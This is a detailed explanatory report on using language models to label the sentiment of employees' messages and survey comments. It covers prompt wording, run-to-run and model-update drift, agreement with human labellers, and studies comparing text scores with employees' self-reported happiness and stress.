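Including earlier messages helps the model interpret replies such as "Sure, why not", which could be friendly or angry. But the model may then attribute a colleague's anger to the person who replied, so the prompt specifies whose message to label. Including the thread also means processing messages from more people, some of whom may not have known that their messages would affect anyone's score.

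Labels are easier to check than numbers. Two people can discuss whether a message is negative, but hardly anyone could justify scoring it −0.6 rather than −0.5. If the firm needs an average, it can convert the labels to numbers afterwards, for example by counting negative as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. With the sample prompt, "no view" counts as 0.

Many guides recommend putting a few labelled examples in the prompt, but the gains vary. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on two datasets of posts from online health communities. In one dataset, adding examples raised the model's F1 score for all three labels, including one that rose from 0.66 to 0.72. In the other, the score rose for one label and stayed about the same or fell slightly for the other two. It's probably best to write clear definitions first, then add examples only for the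 cases the model still gets wrong.

With an "unclear" option, the model doesn't have to give a message a firm label based on a guess. Suppose it labels 30 of 100 messages negative and 10 unclear. If the other labels are right, between 30% and 40% of the messages are negative, and the firm can report that range. Counting the unclear messages as "no view" would give a single figure of 30% and hide the uncertainty.

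Finally, the firm should choose a specific model version and record it with the date, the settings and the full prompt. Many providers also offer a general model name that points to the newest version. If the firm uses that name, the provider can change the model that scores its messages without asking.

### Comparisons on real text

*From Bow To Llms* (Perrotta, 2025), a master's thesis at Wayne State University, is the closest study to the task of reading survey comments. It compared software's scores with experts' ratings on about 5,000 narratives written by employees, covering 21 work-related attitudes and perceptions. Fine-tuned transformers clearly beat word counts. For partly fine-tuned models, each further batch of labelled text helped less than the one before, and simpler topics needed fewer labels. A language model with no task-specific training also performed strongly, and giving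 it 3 to 12 examples helped very little. A firm can therefore get useful labels for survey comments without first building a large training set.

*So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (Akinde, Akinde and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on American students' open survey answers. Four were traditional classifiers trained on about 70,000 tweets, and four were language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 293 answers from 2021, the traditional classifiers each labelled between 37 and 134 as joyful, while the language models each labelled between 55 and 58. Each language model labelled 46 answers as angry.

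Akinde and colleagues' survey results can't support their conclusion that the language models were more accurate, because no person had labelled the answers. Matching totals don't prove that the models agreed, since each could have picked a different set of 46 answers. The prompt also offered only joy, surprise, love, anger, sadness and fear, so the models had to assign one of these emotions even to a neutral remark about parking. The figures for a second survey, from 2019, are unusable because each language model's counts add up to 262, although there were only 142 answers.

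*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study at Google, compared the software with people. It used about 36,000 messages that 372 of the company's developers had written to an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, gave each follow-up message one of five labels, from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 7% of all the messages were labeled negative and 1% positive. Nearly all the rest were neutral or had no label because they opened a conversation.

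Nam and colleagues noticed that the model often labelled pasted error messages as negative. They added a second prompt that separated what the developer wrote from computer output, then scored only the developer's words. To check the labels, they drew 50 messages from each category, and two people labelled them after seeing the surrounding conversation. The software matched their final labels 75% of the time (69% for positive messages, 75% for neutral and 85% for negative).

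The 75% figure comes from an older model and a general-purpose prompt, so a firm starting now could probably do better. But the developers were writing to a machine about its answers. They had less reason to be polite than someone writing to a manager, which may have made their frustration easier to spot.

### Reasons and confidence

Many prompts ask the model to explain its label, and the explanation can be persuasive even when the label is wrong. A model that misread the technical message might write, "The writer uses violent language and says the job is failing," which would seem reasonable to a manager who didn't know the jargon.

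The model produces its reason the same way it produces the label, by choosing likely next words. A reason given after the label may be only text that fits the label. Putting the reason first can influence the label but doesn't make it correct. The prompt in Nam and colleagues' study asked for step-by-step reasoning before the label, and a quarter of the labels still differed from people's. In a much larger test, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with human labels by only about 0.6 percentage points, while explicit classification rules raised it by about 3 points. The models in that part of the test were fairly small, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

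A stated confidence of 95% has the same weakness, because the model can write "95%" without having been right 95% of the time. The firm can test the figure by having careful readers check the labels on 100 messages with that confidence. If they agree with only 80, the figure is too high. Until someone has run this test, ignoring the figure is safer.

Reasons are still useful for finding mistakes. The sample prompt includes a request for supporting words so that a person can check them against the message in a few seconds.

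### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Small changes to a prompt can change many of the labels a model assigns. Alfayez and Binkhonain gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same GitHub comments with seven sets of label wordings, and its F1 score ranged from 0.32 to 0.83. That model is now very old, and some of the wordings were poor.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts asking GPT-4o mini to sort questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number or a place, and tried to give every prompt the same meaning. The best prompt, which told the model to examine the meaning of the question, gave 81% accuracy. The worst, which asked what kind of answer a person asking the question would expect, gave 55%. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found shifts of 12 to 85 percentage points in business-related tasks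 when they changed the prompt, the definition, the context or the model.

Labels change much less when the text is clear. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) used open survey answers to predict how people had rated an experience. Four combinations of prompt and model gave predictions within one point of each other in 94% of 9,961 cases. Nakamura and colleagues tried 64 versions of each prompt and also found that labels changed less on clearer texts. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, two randomly chosen versions of a prompt gave different labels about 6% of the time on texts that human readers agreed about, and 16% of the time on texts they disagreed about.

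A firm can reduce the effect of prompt wording by running several prompts on each message and taking the most common label. When Liu did this with ten prompts, the variation fell by about 90% and accuracy rose by about 9%, at ten times the cost. Disagreement among the prompts also identifies messages that a person should read.

Even the same prompt can give different labels on different days. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times each at a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of variation. On texts that people agreed about, the most consistent model changed its label at least once for about 1% of texts, and the least consistent for 13%. On texts that people disagreed about, one model changed its label for 41%.

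A temperature of zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models' grammar and translation, notes that accuracy can still vary by a few points between repeated runs with fixed settings, and that some models don't accept a temperature of zero in reasoning mode. A low temperature doesn't correct mistakes either. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) warns that a low temperature may leave a firm more exposed to confident errors.

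Random variation between runs matters little for a team average, since some labels will move up and others down, but it matters more for a single message. A manager who sees one "negative" label should know whether a second run would have produced it again.

### When the model changes

Changing the model is more dangerous than random variation because it can push thousands of labels in the same direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates to models that scored essays. All five changed how harshly the model marked, and four clearly changed its agreement with human markers. Agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by a larger amount between 4.5 and 4.6. The study used essays rather than chat messages, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a newer version will score the firm's messages better.

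Choosing a fixed version of a model helps, but its behavior may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a change in a Claude model, although the provider says it doesn't update the model behind an existing name. In June, at one low-effort setting, the model used its reasoning mode in 59% of runs. Later, under the same name and setting, it never used that mode. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in eight runs of a dated version of GPT-4o in May and none in eight identical runs in June. The second paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but this is an inference from a single case.

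The change can also happen in the middle of a reporting period. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the scores chatbots gave the same list of items every day for a month. Scores from Mistral's chatbot moved further from their starting point than most others, mainly because the company changed its system mid-month. Reordering the list also changed every chatbot's scores. A firm that scores messages in batches could therefore get different results by sorting them differently, so scoring them one at a time is safer.

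An unannounced change to the model could easily look like a fall in morale. Suppose the invented firm counts positive messages as +1, neutral ones as 0 and negative ones as −1. In a normal week, the support team sends 120 messages, of which 36 are positive, 72 neutral and 12 negative, so the average is its usual +0.20. Over the weekend the provider updates the model, and the new version classifies curt requests such as "Need this by five" as negative instead of neutral. The next week's messages have the same mix, but 18 requests now count as negative. The average falls to +0.05, the dip that the head of department saw on the dashboard, although nobody on the team feels any different.

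The firm can detect this by keeping a few hundred old messages as an anchor set and scoring them again every week with the same prompt. The messages never change, so any clear shift in their average score must come from the software. This also separates a model update from the effect of a new AI writing assistant, which might change the messages people send but would not change the anchor set's scores.

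The anchor set should include sarcasm, technical language and polite complaints, and the firm should check the results for each type separately. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that one part of the measured bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, a change that a single average could have hidden.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets standards the user has set. For sentiment scores, the firm could run the old and new versions side by side for a month, then rescore earlier months with the new one so that every score on the chart comes from the same model. It should do this early, because old versions become unavailable. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider restricted access to one of the models being tested. Rescoring also requires the firm to keep old messages, which employees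 may reasonably dislike. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids many of these problems, because no outside company can change the model.

### Checking the labels against careful readers

Vendors measure accuracy on other people's messages. A firm that wants to know how many labelling errors the software makes on its own employees' messages needs people to label a sample of them.

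1. Draw about 400 messages at random and remove the names. Add extra messages that the software labelled positive or negative, because a random sample may contain very few of them.
2. Give two or three people the same rules and the same earlier messages that the model receives. They should know the firm's jargon, and they shouldn't manage the people who wrote the messages.
3. Have them label the messages separately, without seeing the software's labels, and allow "unclear".
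4. Measure how often they agree, discuss the disagreements and improve the rules. Then test the new rules on fresh messages.
5. Compare the software's labels with theirs, and sort the errors by type.

Software can't reliably match labellers who disagree with each other, so their agreement has to be checked first. Simple percentages can make that agreement look better than it is. If two people each label 90% of messages neutral and choose them at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers use measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If the same two people agreed on 90% of messages, kappa would be only 0.44. The two labellers in the Google study reached 0.72 before they discussed their disagreements.

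Nakamura and colleagues tested how much people's agreement with each other limits software's agreement with them. They and 13 language models labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed best, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the weakest model agreed with them at levels from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The texts that were difficult for the models were mostly the ones that were difficult for people. The researchers hadn't trained together or discussed difficult cases, so a practised team might have agreed more often and set a higher standard for the models.

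The task most like sentiment analysis gave the worst result. When the three researchers judged whether passages from political speeches were emotive, they agreed only about as often as chance would predict. One disputed passage included a British politician's promise, "I shall be delighted to meet her", the kind of sentence that is common in office email.

Better rules can help a great deal. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the three of them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer rules, so a firm should test its final prompt on the model it will use. To find cases the rules don't cover, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reading the texts on which several models disagree.

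Sorting the errors by type shows the firm what to fix. Alfayez and Binkhonain did this for 68 texts that all nine of their best general set-ups had labelled wrongly. The table below gives their percentages, with invented examples. The last two types come from the technical message and from the Google study, so they have no percentage.

| Type of error | Example | What goes wrong | Share of the 68 | What to try |
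|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers see the feeling differently | "Well, that was quite a meeting." | The software picks one of several reasonable labels | 60% | Clearer rules and an "unclear" label |
| Bad or good news in a neutral tone | "The login page doesn't work." | A report of a fault counts as a complaint | 22% | Tell the model to separate facts from feelings |
| Politeness | "Thanks! Could we stop doing this on Fridays?" | The courtesy hides the complaint | 9% | Ask about a named target, such as workload |
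| Sarcasm, irony and humour | "Great, the release slipped again." | The software takes the words literally | 4% | Include the earlier messages |
| Other people's feelings | "The client is furious." | The client's anger counts as the writer's | 4% | Ask only about the writer |
| Technical words | "Kill the failing job." | Ordinary jargon counts as anger | – | List the firm's jargon in the prompt |
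| Pasted text | An error log | The computer's output counts as the writer's words | – | Remove it before scoring |

Sarcasm's share may be small because sarcastic messages were rare in those collections, so it doesn't show that software handles sarcasm well. The table could look very different for a firm whose staff joke a lot.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the software gets 40 of 400 messages wrong. If half the errors raise the score and half lower it by the same amount, the average doesn't change. But if 30 of the 40 are polite complaints that the software scored +1 instead of −1, those 30 alone raise the average by 0.15, which would be enough to cancel out the dip on the support team's chart.

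## How closely the scores match what employees report feeling

Even if the firm's software labelled every message correctly, the head of department still wouldn't know how the support team feels about its work. Two people on the team might both write, "No problem, I'll sort it tonight," when one likes the job and the other has just applied to a competitor. Both a careful reader and perfect software would give the two messages the same label.

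Researchers have asked people how they feel and compared the answers with sentiment scores for their daily reports, survey comments, spoken diaries and social media posts. The results range from no relation to a fairly strong one.

### Why perfect reading would not be enough

Employees' feelings affect what they write, and the software then scores the text. Better software improves only the second step. Suppose expressed sentiment in a department correlates with felt sentiment at 0.5, and the software's scores correlate with expressed sentiment at 0.8. If the software's errors are unrelated to how people feel, its scores will correlate with felt sentiment at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Even perfect software would raise that only to 0.5, the correlation between expressed and felt sentiment.

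Tone and mood can also change separately. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial, compared a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills with a general chatbot. The tone of participants' writing improved more with the mindfulness chatbot, but the mood ratings they gave by choosing an emoji did not differ clearly between the two groups. Someone who saw only the text scores would have concluded that the mindfulness chatbot left people in a better mood. An emoji scale is coarse, though, so it may have missed a small difference.

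Readers and writers don't always agree even about what a text expresses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who used 28 labels to mark the emotions they thought their own posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, and the models did better than the people for most emotions. Choosing among 28 labels is much harder than telling positive from negative, so software that only scores tone should do better.

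Agreement was much higher when people wrote about their jobs and readers only had to judge how positive the text was. In *The promise of open survey questions*, Wijngaards, Burger and van Exel (2019) asked workers to describe their job and then rate how positive the description was. The average rating from three readers correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.79. It correlated with the workers' job satisfaction at 0.73, which is high, but they were answering a direct question about their job in an anonymous survey.

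### Who is happier, and when

An employer might want to know which employees are happier than others, when an employee is happier than usual, or which group is happier. Each question needs its own test, because a score can be accurate for one and inaccurate for another. The following example uses two invented employees, Mina and Oscar, on three days each.

| | Bad day | Ordinary day | Good day |
|---|---|---|---|
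| Mina's happiness (0–10) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Mina's sentiment score | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Oscar's happiness (0–10) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Oscar's sentiment score | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Mina writes curtly, and Oscar puts an exclamation mark after everything. For each of them, the score has a correlation of 1 with how they feel from day to day, so it has excellent within-person validity. But it has no between-person validity here, because it ranks Oscar above Mina even though he felt worse on his best day than she did on her worst. Pooling all six days would give a correlation of −0.69, which doesn't describe either person. A score can also separate contented employees from miserable ones over a year but fail to show that someone felt worse on Tuesday than on Monday.

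To test between-person validity, an analyst compares employees' average scores with their average answers. To test within-person validity, the analyst needs repeated scores and answers from the same people, and measures each one as a difference from that person's average.

For groups, the analyst compares the average scores of many teams with their average survey answers. Averaging removes some individual differences in writing style, since people whose style raises their scores may offset people whose style lowers them. It doesn't remove habits that a whole team shares. If the sales team writes more cheerfully than the engineers out of habit, sales will consistently look happier, even if both teams feel the same.

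Each team also counts as only one observation, however many messages it sends. If team scores and team survey results correlate at 0.4 across ten teams, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.31 to 0.82. Across all 100 teams at the invented firm, the range would be 0.22 to 0.55.

There is some evidence that text can indicate how satisfied a group is. *The Language of Well-Being*, a study of everyday speech, describes earlier research that predicted the life satisfaction of American counties from local tweets, although the tweets and survey answers came from different people. However, a county has far more writers than a team of eight, and the workplace studies below tested the scores for individual people and days, not for teams.

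### Daily reports at two Japanese companies

*Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of whether workplace text can show when someone is happier than usual. At the end of each workday, volunteers at two companies wrote roughly three lines on any subject and answered "Were you happy today?" on a scale from 0 to 10. One person who wrote "Insufficient time... I am exhausted..." gave the day a 1, and another who wrote about being able to nap when working from home gave theirs a 7.

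Hayashi and colleagues fine-tuned a Japanese version of BERT on 1,725 reports that 92 employees of an advertising and marketing company wrote over two months. They also used an 8-billion-parameter Japanese version of Meta's Llama, which is small enough to run on a company's own computers. They gave Llama no examples, only a short instruction to estimate the writer's happiness as a whole number from 0 to 10.

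They then tested both models on 652 reports that 11 employees of an electronics manufacturer wrote over six months. This is harder than testing on held-back reports from the first company, and more useful, because an employer that buys such a tool will also use it on people whose writing it wasn't trained on.

| Employee | Reports | Average happiness (standard deviation) | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Llama |
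|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8.00 (0.00) | none possible | none possible |
| 2 | 35 | 5.89 (1.59) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 48 | 7.85 (1.22) | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 75 | 5.05 (1.63) | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 53 | 4.02 (2.67) | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 61 | 7.97 (0.75) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 87 | 5.61 (1.84) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 66 | 7.62 (1.85) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 47 | 4.81 (1.12) | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 91 | 5.42 (1.55) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
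| 11 | 71 | 5.73 (1.88) | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The researchers had chosen a correlation of 0.40 as a rough sign that the method was feasible, and they say it is not a standard for workplace use. BERT reached it for nine of the 11 employees and Llama for eight. Some of those correlations are uncertain. For employee 6, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.59.

These are good results for a small model with a one-line prompt, and newer models would probably do better. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. BERT's mean absolute error ranged from 1.04 to 2.78 points, depending on the employee, and averaged 1.52. Llama's ranged from 0.76 to 4.39 and averaged 1.71. For the employee it scored least accurately, Llama's scores were off by more than four points on average, which is like scoring an 8 as a 4.

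Guessing each employee's average rating every day, without reading anything they wrote, would have produced smaller errors than either model. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the root mean squared error of those guesses (an average error that gives big misses more weight) would be about 1.45 points, compared with 1.87 for BERT and 2.07 for Llama. The models followed most people's ups and downs but often scored them too high or too low overall, as with Mina and Oscar. An employer could correct much of this by collecting a few weeks of ratings from each person and adjusting that person's scores to match, but that would mean running a survey as well.

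Employee 1 answered 8 on all 18 days, so it is impossible to calculate a correlation with the models' estimates, which did vary from day to day. This person may really have been equally happy every day, in which case the models were wrong. Or the person may have ticked 8 out of habit, while the models' estimates reflected real changes that the ratings didn't. An employer can't tell which from the data, so it should report such people as untested instead of leaving them out of the results.

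Both models failed on Employee 3, who often used the expression "A nice day that..." in the reports. Office writing is full of stock phrases like this, and a model can learn very little from a repeated "Hope you're well." The models tended to do better for people who wrote longer sentences and varied their wording. With only ten people to compare, though, these patterns could be due to chance.

From April 2023, the text of Employee 5's reports became uniform and most of the ratings were 0. Much of Llama's correlation of 0.72 for this employee may come from the contrast between the months before and after the change, which is easier to detect than the difference between two ordinary days. Several colleagues also wrote fewer reports from April, and the researchers suspect that changes in their circumstances had put them under stress. If so, there was less text to analyze when an employer would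 most have wanted it.

Eleven people, ten of them men, are too few to show how often the method would fail elsewhere. The setting also made the models' task easier. The employees had volunteered, and they wrote each report alongside a question about their happiness, which chat messages don't have. Someone about to choose a score of 2 may write a gloomier report to match, and putting a bad day into words can itself change how a person feels about it. The question also wasn't about the job, since one employee gave a day a 10 after an evening of wine and good company.

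### Stress and mood in spoken diaries

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, tested a newer model on many more people. For 15 days, 279 South Korean call-centre workers recorded short spoken answers about their mood in the morning and their stress at midday and in the evening. They also rated their stress from 0 to 10 twice a day. Annotators typed up the recordings, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each day's text for 13 features, including negative emotion, time pressure and physical complaints.

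The researchers compared workers' scores with their own averages and with their colleagues' scores, and the results sometimes differed. When a worker's negative emotion score was one standard deviation above that worker's own average, stress was 0.68 points higher. Workers whose average score was one standard deviation above their colleagues' had stress 0.57 points higher. Workers were slightly more stressed (0.09 points) when they mentioned physical complaints, such as headaches, more than they usually did, but those who generally mentioned them more than their colleagues were no more stressed (0.00 points).

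Jeong and colleagues also tested how much the text added to what they already knew. Age, personality, symptoms of depression, the number of words spoken and a few other facts explained 13.2% of the variation in daily stress. Adding scores from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a widely used word-list program, raised this to 16.9%. Adding GPT-5.2's scores instead raised it to 30.4%, and adding both raised it to 31.3%. GPT-5.2's scores therefore added more than four times as much as LIWC's, which added almost nothing once GPT-5.2's were included.

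Even so, about 70% of the variation remained unexplained, and the mean absolute error fell only from 1.63 points to 1.41. The workers had answered direct questions about their stress, which makes it much easier to estimate than it would be from their chat messages. The figures also exclude 207 of the 486 people who enrolled, 165 of them because they had not completed the final questionnaire. If stressed people were more likely to drop out, the results describe a calmer group than the one that enrolled.

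In a study of mental health symptoms, changes within a person were harder to detect than differences between people. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, asked 108 American adults to talk for about a minute each day about the day's most significant event and how they had felt. Six language models scored the transcripts for five kinds of symptom. Their combined scores correlated with people's own daily answers at 0.42 on average for differences between people and 0.28 for changes from a person's usual level. Scores for negative emotion had the highest correlations, at 0.61 and 0.43.

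Ringwald and colleagues point out that 0.42 is close to the typical agreement between people's own reports of their symptoms and reports by others who know them (0.43 to 0.45). This is impressive for a minute of speech, but agreement at that level also means that friends and family are often wrong about how someone feels.

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional support chatbot for two weeks and compared its estimates of their feelings with their own ratings over 1,093 sessions. The estimates were more accurate for how pleasant a feeling was than for how calm or worked up the person was. An employer may need to know how worked up people are, because a worn-out team needs different help from a furious one. Whether users felt understood also had little to do with how accurate the estimates were, so staff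 praise for a tool's insight is weak evidence that its scores are right.

*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.78 between language models' scores and self-reports when people answered open questions about their inner state. The paper describes these results as a likely upper limit for text that has less to do with the writer's feelings, such as notes in medical records. The same limit probably applies to employees' messages about a delayed release.

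### Survey answers about the job

The most detailed evidence on the sources of error for job satisfaction comes from Wijngaards and colleagues. They surveyed 996 workers in the US and the UK in December 2017, and 116 of them again in March 2019. Everyone rated their job satisfaction from 0 to 10, answered the open question "How do you think about your job as a whole?", and listed three to five adjectives that described their job. Three word-list programs (LIWC, SentimentR and SentiStrength) and three human readers scored the text.

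The researchers measured three kinds of error. In this table, a higher number means less error.

| Kind of error | Where it comes from | How they measured it | Open question | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific factor error | The word list doesn't suit the task | Correlation between each program and the human readers | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Algorithm error | Different programs score the same text differently | Agreement among the three programs (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.19 | 0.51 |
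| Transient error | Passing moods and other temporary influences | Correlation between a program's scores in 2017 and 2019 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.31 |

Specific factor error is roughly the error a firm would find by comparing its software's labels with those of careful readers. Because of algorithm error, an employer could change vendors and see its morale scores rise or fall even though nobody's answers had changed. Part of the algorithm error arose because the researchers converted all the scores to a five-point scale, which suited LIWC badly.

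The transient error figures are harder to interpret because people's job satisfaction can change in the 15 months between surveys. Answers to the 0–10 question correlated at 0.50 between the two surveys, and human readers' ratings of the open answers correlated at 0.54. The programs' scores for the same open answers had an average correlation of about 0.26. Real changes in satisfaction would have lowered all three figures, so the programs' extra instability probably came from how they scored the text.

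Asking for adjectives worked better than the open question, as long as software did the scoring. The programs' scores for the adjectives correlated with job satisfaction at 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.39 to 0.46 for the open answers. A program can easily look up "boring" or "rewarding", but full answers also contain spelling mistakes, irrelevant words and sentences such as "I do not like my work", which a program may score as positive because of the word "like".

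Human readers had the opposite result. Their ratings of the open answers correlated with job satisfaction at 0.73, and their ratings of the adjectives at 0.63. The open answers therefore contained more information about satisfaction, but the word lists couldn't extract it. "Challenging" was one of the ten most common adjectives among both satisfied and dissatisfied workers, and only a full answer shows which kind of challenge the writer means. Wijngaards and colleagues didn't test a language model, but a model that can interpret full sentences should also do better with the open question. The advice to ask for adjectives probably no longer applies to employers that use such a model.

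The readers' ratings of the open answers to a general question correlated at 0.60 with satisfaction with the work itself but at only 0.36 with satisfaction with pay, so an employer that wants to know how employees feel about pay has to ask about it specifically.

Speer, Perrotta and colleagues (2023), in *Turning words into numbers*, reached a similar conclusion with a large sample of employees. They built software that scores each comment for its relevance to 28 work attitudes and perceptions and for how positively it describes each one. The positivity scores were reliable and valid, particularly when the comment was relevant to the attitude being measured. Speer and colleagues therefore advise employers to write questions that draw out the attitude they want to measure. Employers don't have that control with passive listening, because employees don't choose the subjects of their chat messages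 with measurement in mind.

### What language models fix and what they don't

Much of the research that made psychologists doubt text scores used word lists. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings throughout the day. The number of emotion words in their Facebook posts neither predicted their feelings nor was predicted by them. When other people read the same posts and rated how emotional they were, those ratings did predict the writers' feelings in every analysis, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed.

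More data didn't solve the problem. When Kross and colleagues simulated much larger numbers of observations, word counts became significantly related to feelings, but in three of six models the relation was the opposite of what would be expected. A misleading pattern can therefore look very certain when a vendor analyzes billions of messages.

*The Language of Well-Being* found the same weakness in speech. Its 185 students wore recorders that captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and rated their emotions four times a day. LIWC's emotion scores had no clear relation to the students' ratings, within or between people. The number of words a student spoke was a better guide, and more talk was associated with more positive emotion (a standardised effect of 0.20).

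People who listened to the recordings did better than LIWC at following each student's changes in positive emotion (0.37) and negative emotion (0.16). They could also hear the students' tone of voice, which transcripts don't contain. The listeners were much worse at judging which students were happier in general (0.13 for positive emotion). In the diaries that Ringwald and colleagues studied, by contrast, differences between people were easier to detect than changes within them. Neither task seems to be consistently easier, so success at one doesn't show that a method can do the other.

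Word lists have sometimes matched what people report feeling. Tov, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries*, asked 206 students in Singapore to describe one good and one bad event every day for three weeks. Students who used more negative words also reported more negative emotion, and the same was true of positive words and positive emotion. In a second study, 139 students wrote twice a week for eight weeks, and only the result for negative emotion replicated. Neither study found a relation between word use and overall life satisfaction.

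Tov and colleagues suggest that results depend on how many pieces of writing each person provides, whether the writing is about the person's own experiences, and whether it covers the same period as the survey question. An employer can easily match the periods by comparing March's messages with a question about March, rather than one about the job in general, which covers years that the messages don't.

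Language models have largely removed the errors that come from ignoring context. Tov and colleagues describe a word-list analysis of pager messages from 11 September 2001. Anger seemed to rise sharply all day, partly because an automated technical message kept repeating the word "critical". A current model would rarely make that mistake, and the improvement over LIWC that Jeong and colleagues measured shows how much such mistakes had weakened LIWC's results.

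A language model can't recover a feeling that left no trace in the text. Stock phrases, politeness, silence, subjects unrelated to the job and short messages limit it as much as they limit a human reader. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) analysed notes about students' concerns that had a median length of three words. Many chat messages are just as short. Even with newer language models, adding the notes explained at most 3.7 percentage points more of the variation in the students' health measures.

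### Employees' answers contain errors too

When a text score disagrees with a survey answer, the survey answer may be the one that is wrong. People tick the same box every week, misremember the month, or answer while annoyed about something else. Jeong and colleagues had three experts review 42 cases in which a model's prediction of high or low stress disagreed with a standard questionnaire. When the model predicted high stress and the questionnaire indicated low stress, 53% of the causes the experts chose were weaknesses of the questionnaire. In the opposite cases, half the causes were weaknesses of the model.

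That review is only modest evidence against the questionnaire, because the experts were among the paper's authors and could see both the prediction and the questionnaire result when they chose a cause. But they also had 15 days of transcripts and daily ratings for each person, more than most managers will have.

Random errors in a survey lower its correlation with other measures. If a survey's reliability is 0.64, even a perfect measure of how people feel would correlate with it at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A firm that required a correlation of 0.9 would therefore reject a perfect tool. Any judgement of the text scores has to account for the survey's reliability.

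Errors that affect the survey and the text in the same way are more dangerous, because they can make a bad measure look good. Suppose some employees fear their manager and others don't. Those who do tick 9 on the survey and write cheerfully, while the rest tick 6 and write frankly. The two measures will agree closely, but both will be wrong about who is happy. Employees need to be able to answer the survey honestly, which usually means that nobody at the firm can see individual answers.

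### A trial the firm could run

An employer can test the scores on its own staff before anyone uses them to make a decision, instead of relying on studies of Japanese employees or Singaporean students. Suppose the invented firm wants to know whether chat scores can show when customer support staff are less satisfied than usual.

1. **Write down the question and the pass mark.** The firm chooses the text, the model, the prompt and the statistics before it sees any results. Otherwise it can try ten versions and report the one that worked.
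2. **Ask for volunteers.** An outside researcher holds the data, managers see no individual results, and people can leave at any time without giving a reason. The researcher records how many people in each job type declined.
3. **Ask a short question every week for six months.** For example: "How satisfied were you with your job this week, from 0 to 10?" The question should arrive separately from the writing, so that it doesn't prompt people to mention their feelings.
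4. **Score each week's messages and compare them with that week's answer.** The researcher also records weeks in which someone wrote too little to score.
5. **Compare the scores with a simple alternative.** Last month's average survey answer is a good one, because the firm could have it without reading any messages.
6. **Repeat the test in a second department.** Nobody changes the prompt, the model or the pass mark in between.

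Vendors' demonstrations are most likely to leave out the comparison with last month's survey. People who were satisfied in March are mostly still satisfied in April, so last month's answer is often a hard prediction to improve on. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, stable differences between students accounted for 53% to 91% of the variation in the measures, which left little weekly change for text to explain.

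Suppose last month's answers predict this month's with a mean absolute error of 0.80 points on a ten-point scale. The error is 1.10 using the chat scores alone and 0.76 using both. The chat scores therefore add some information, but the firm would be reading everyone's messages to reduce the error by 0.04 points. If it had decided beforehand that the scores must cut the error by at least 10%, to 0.72, they would fail that test.

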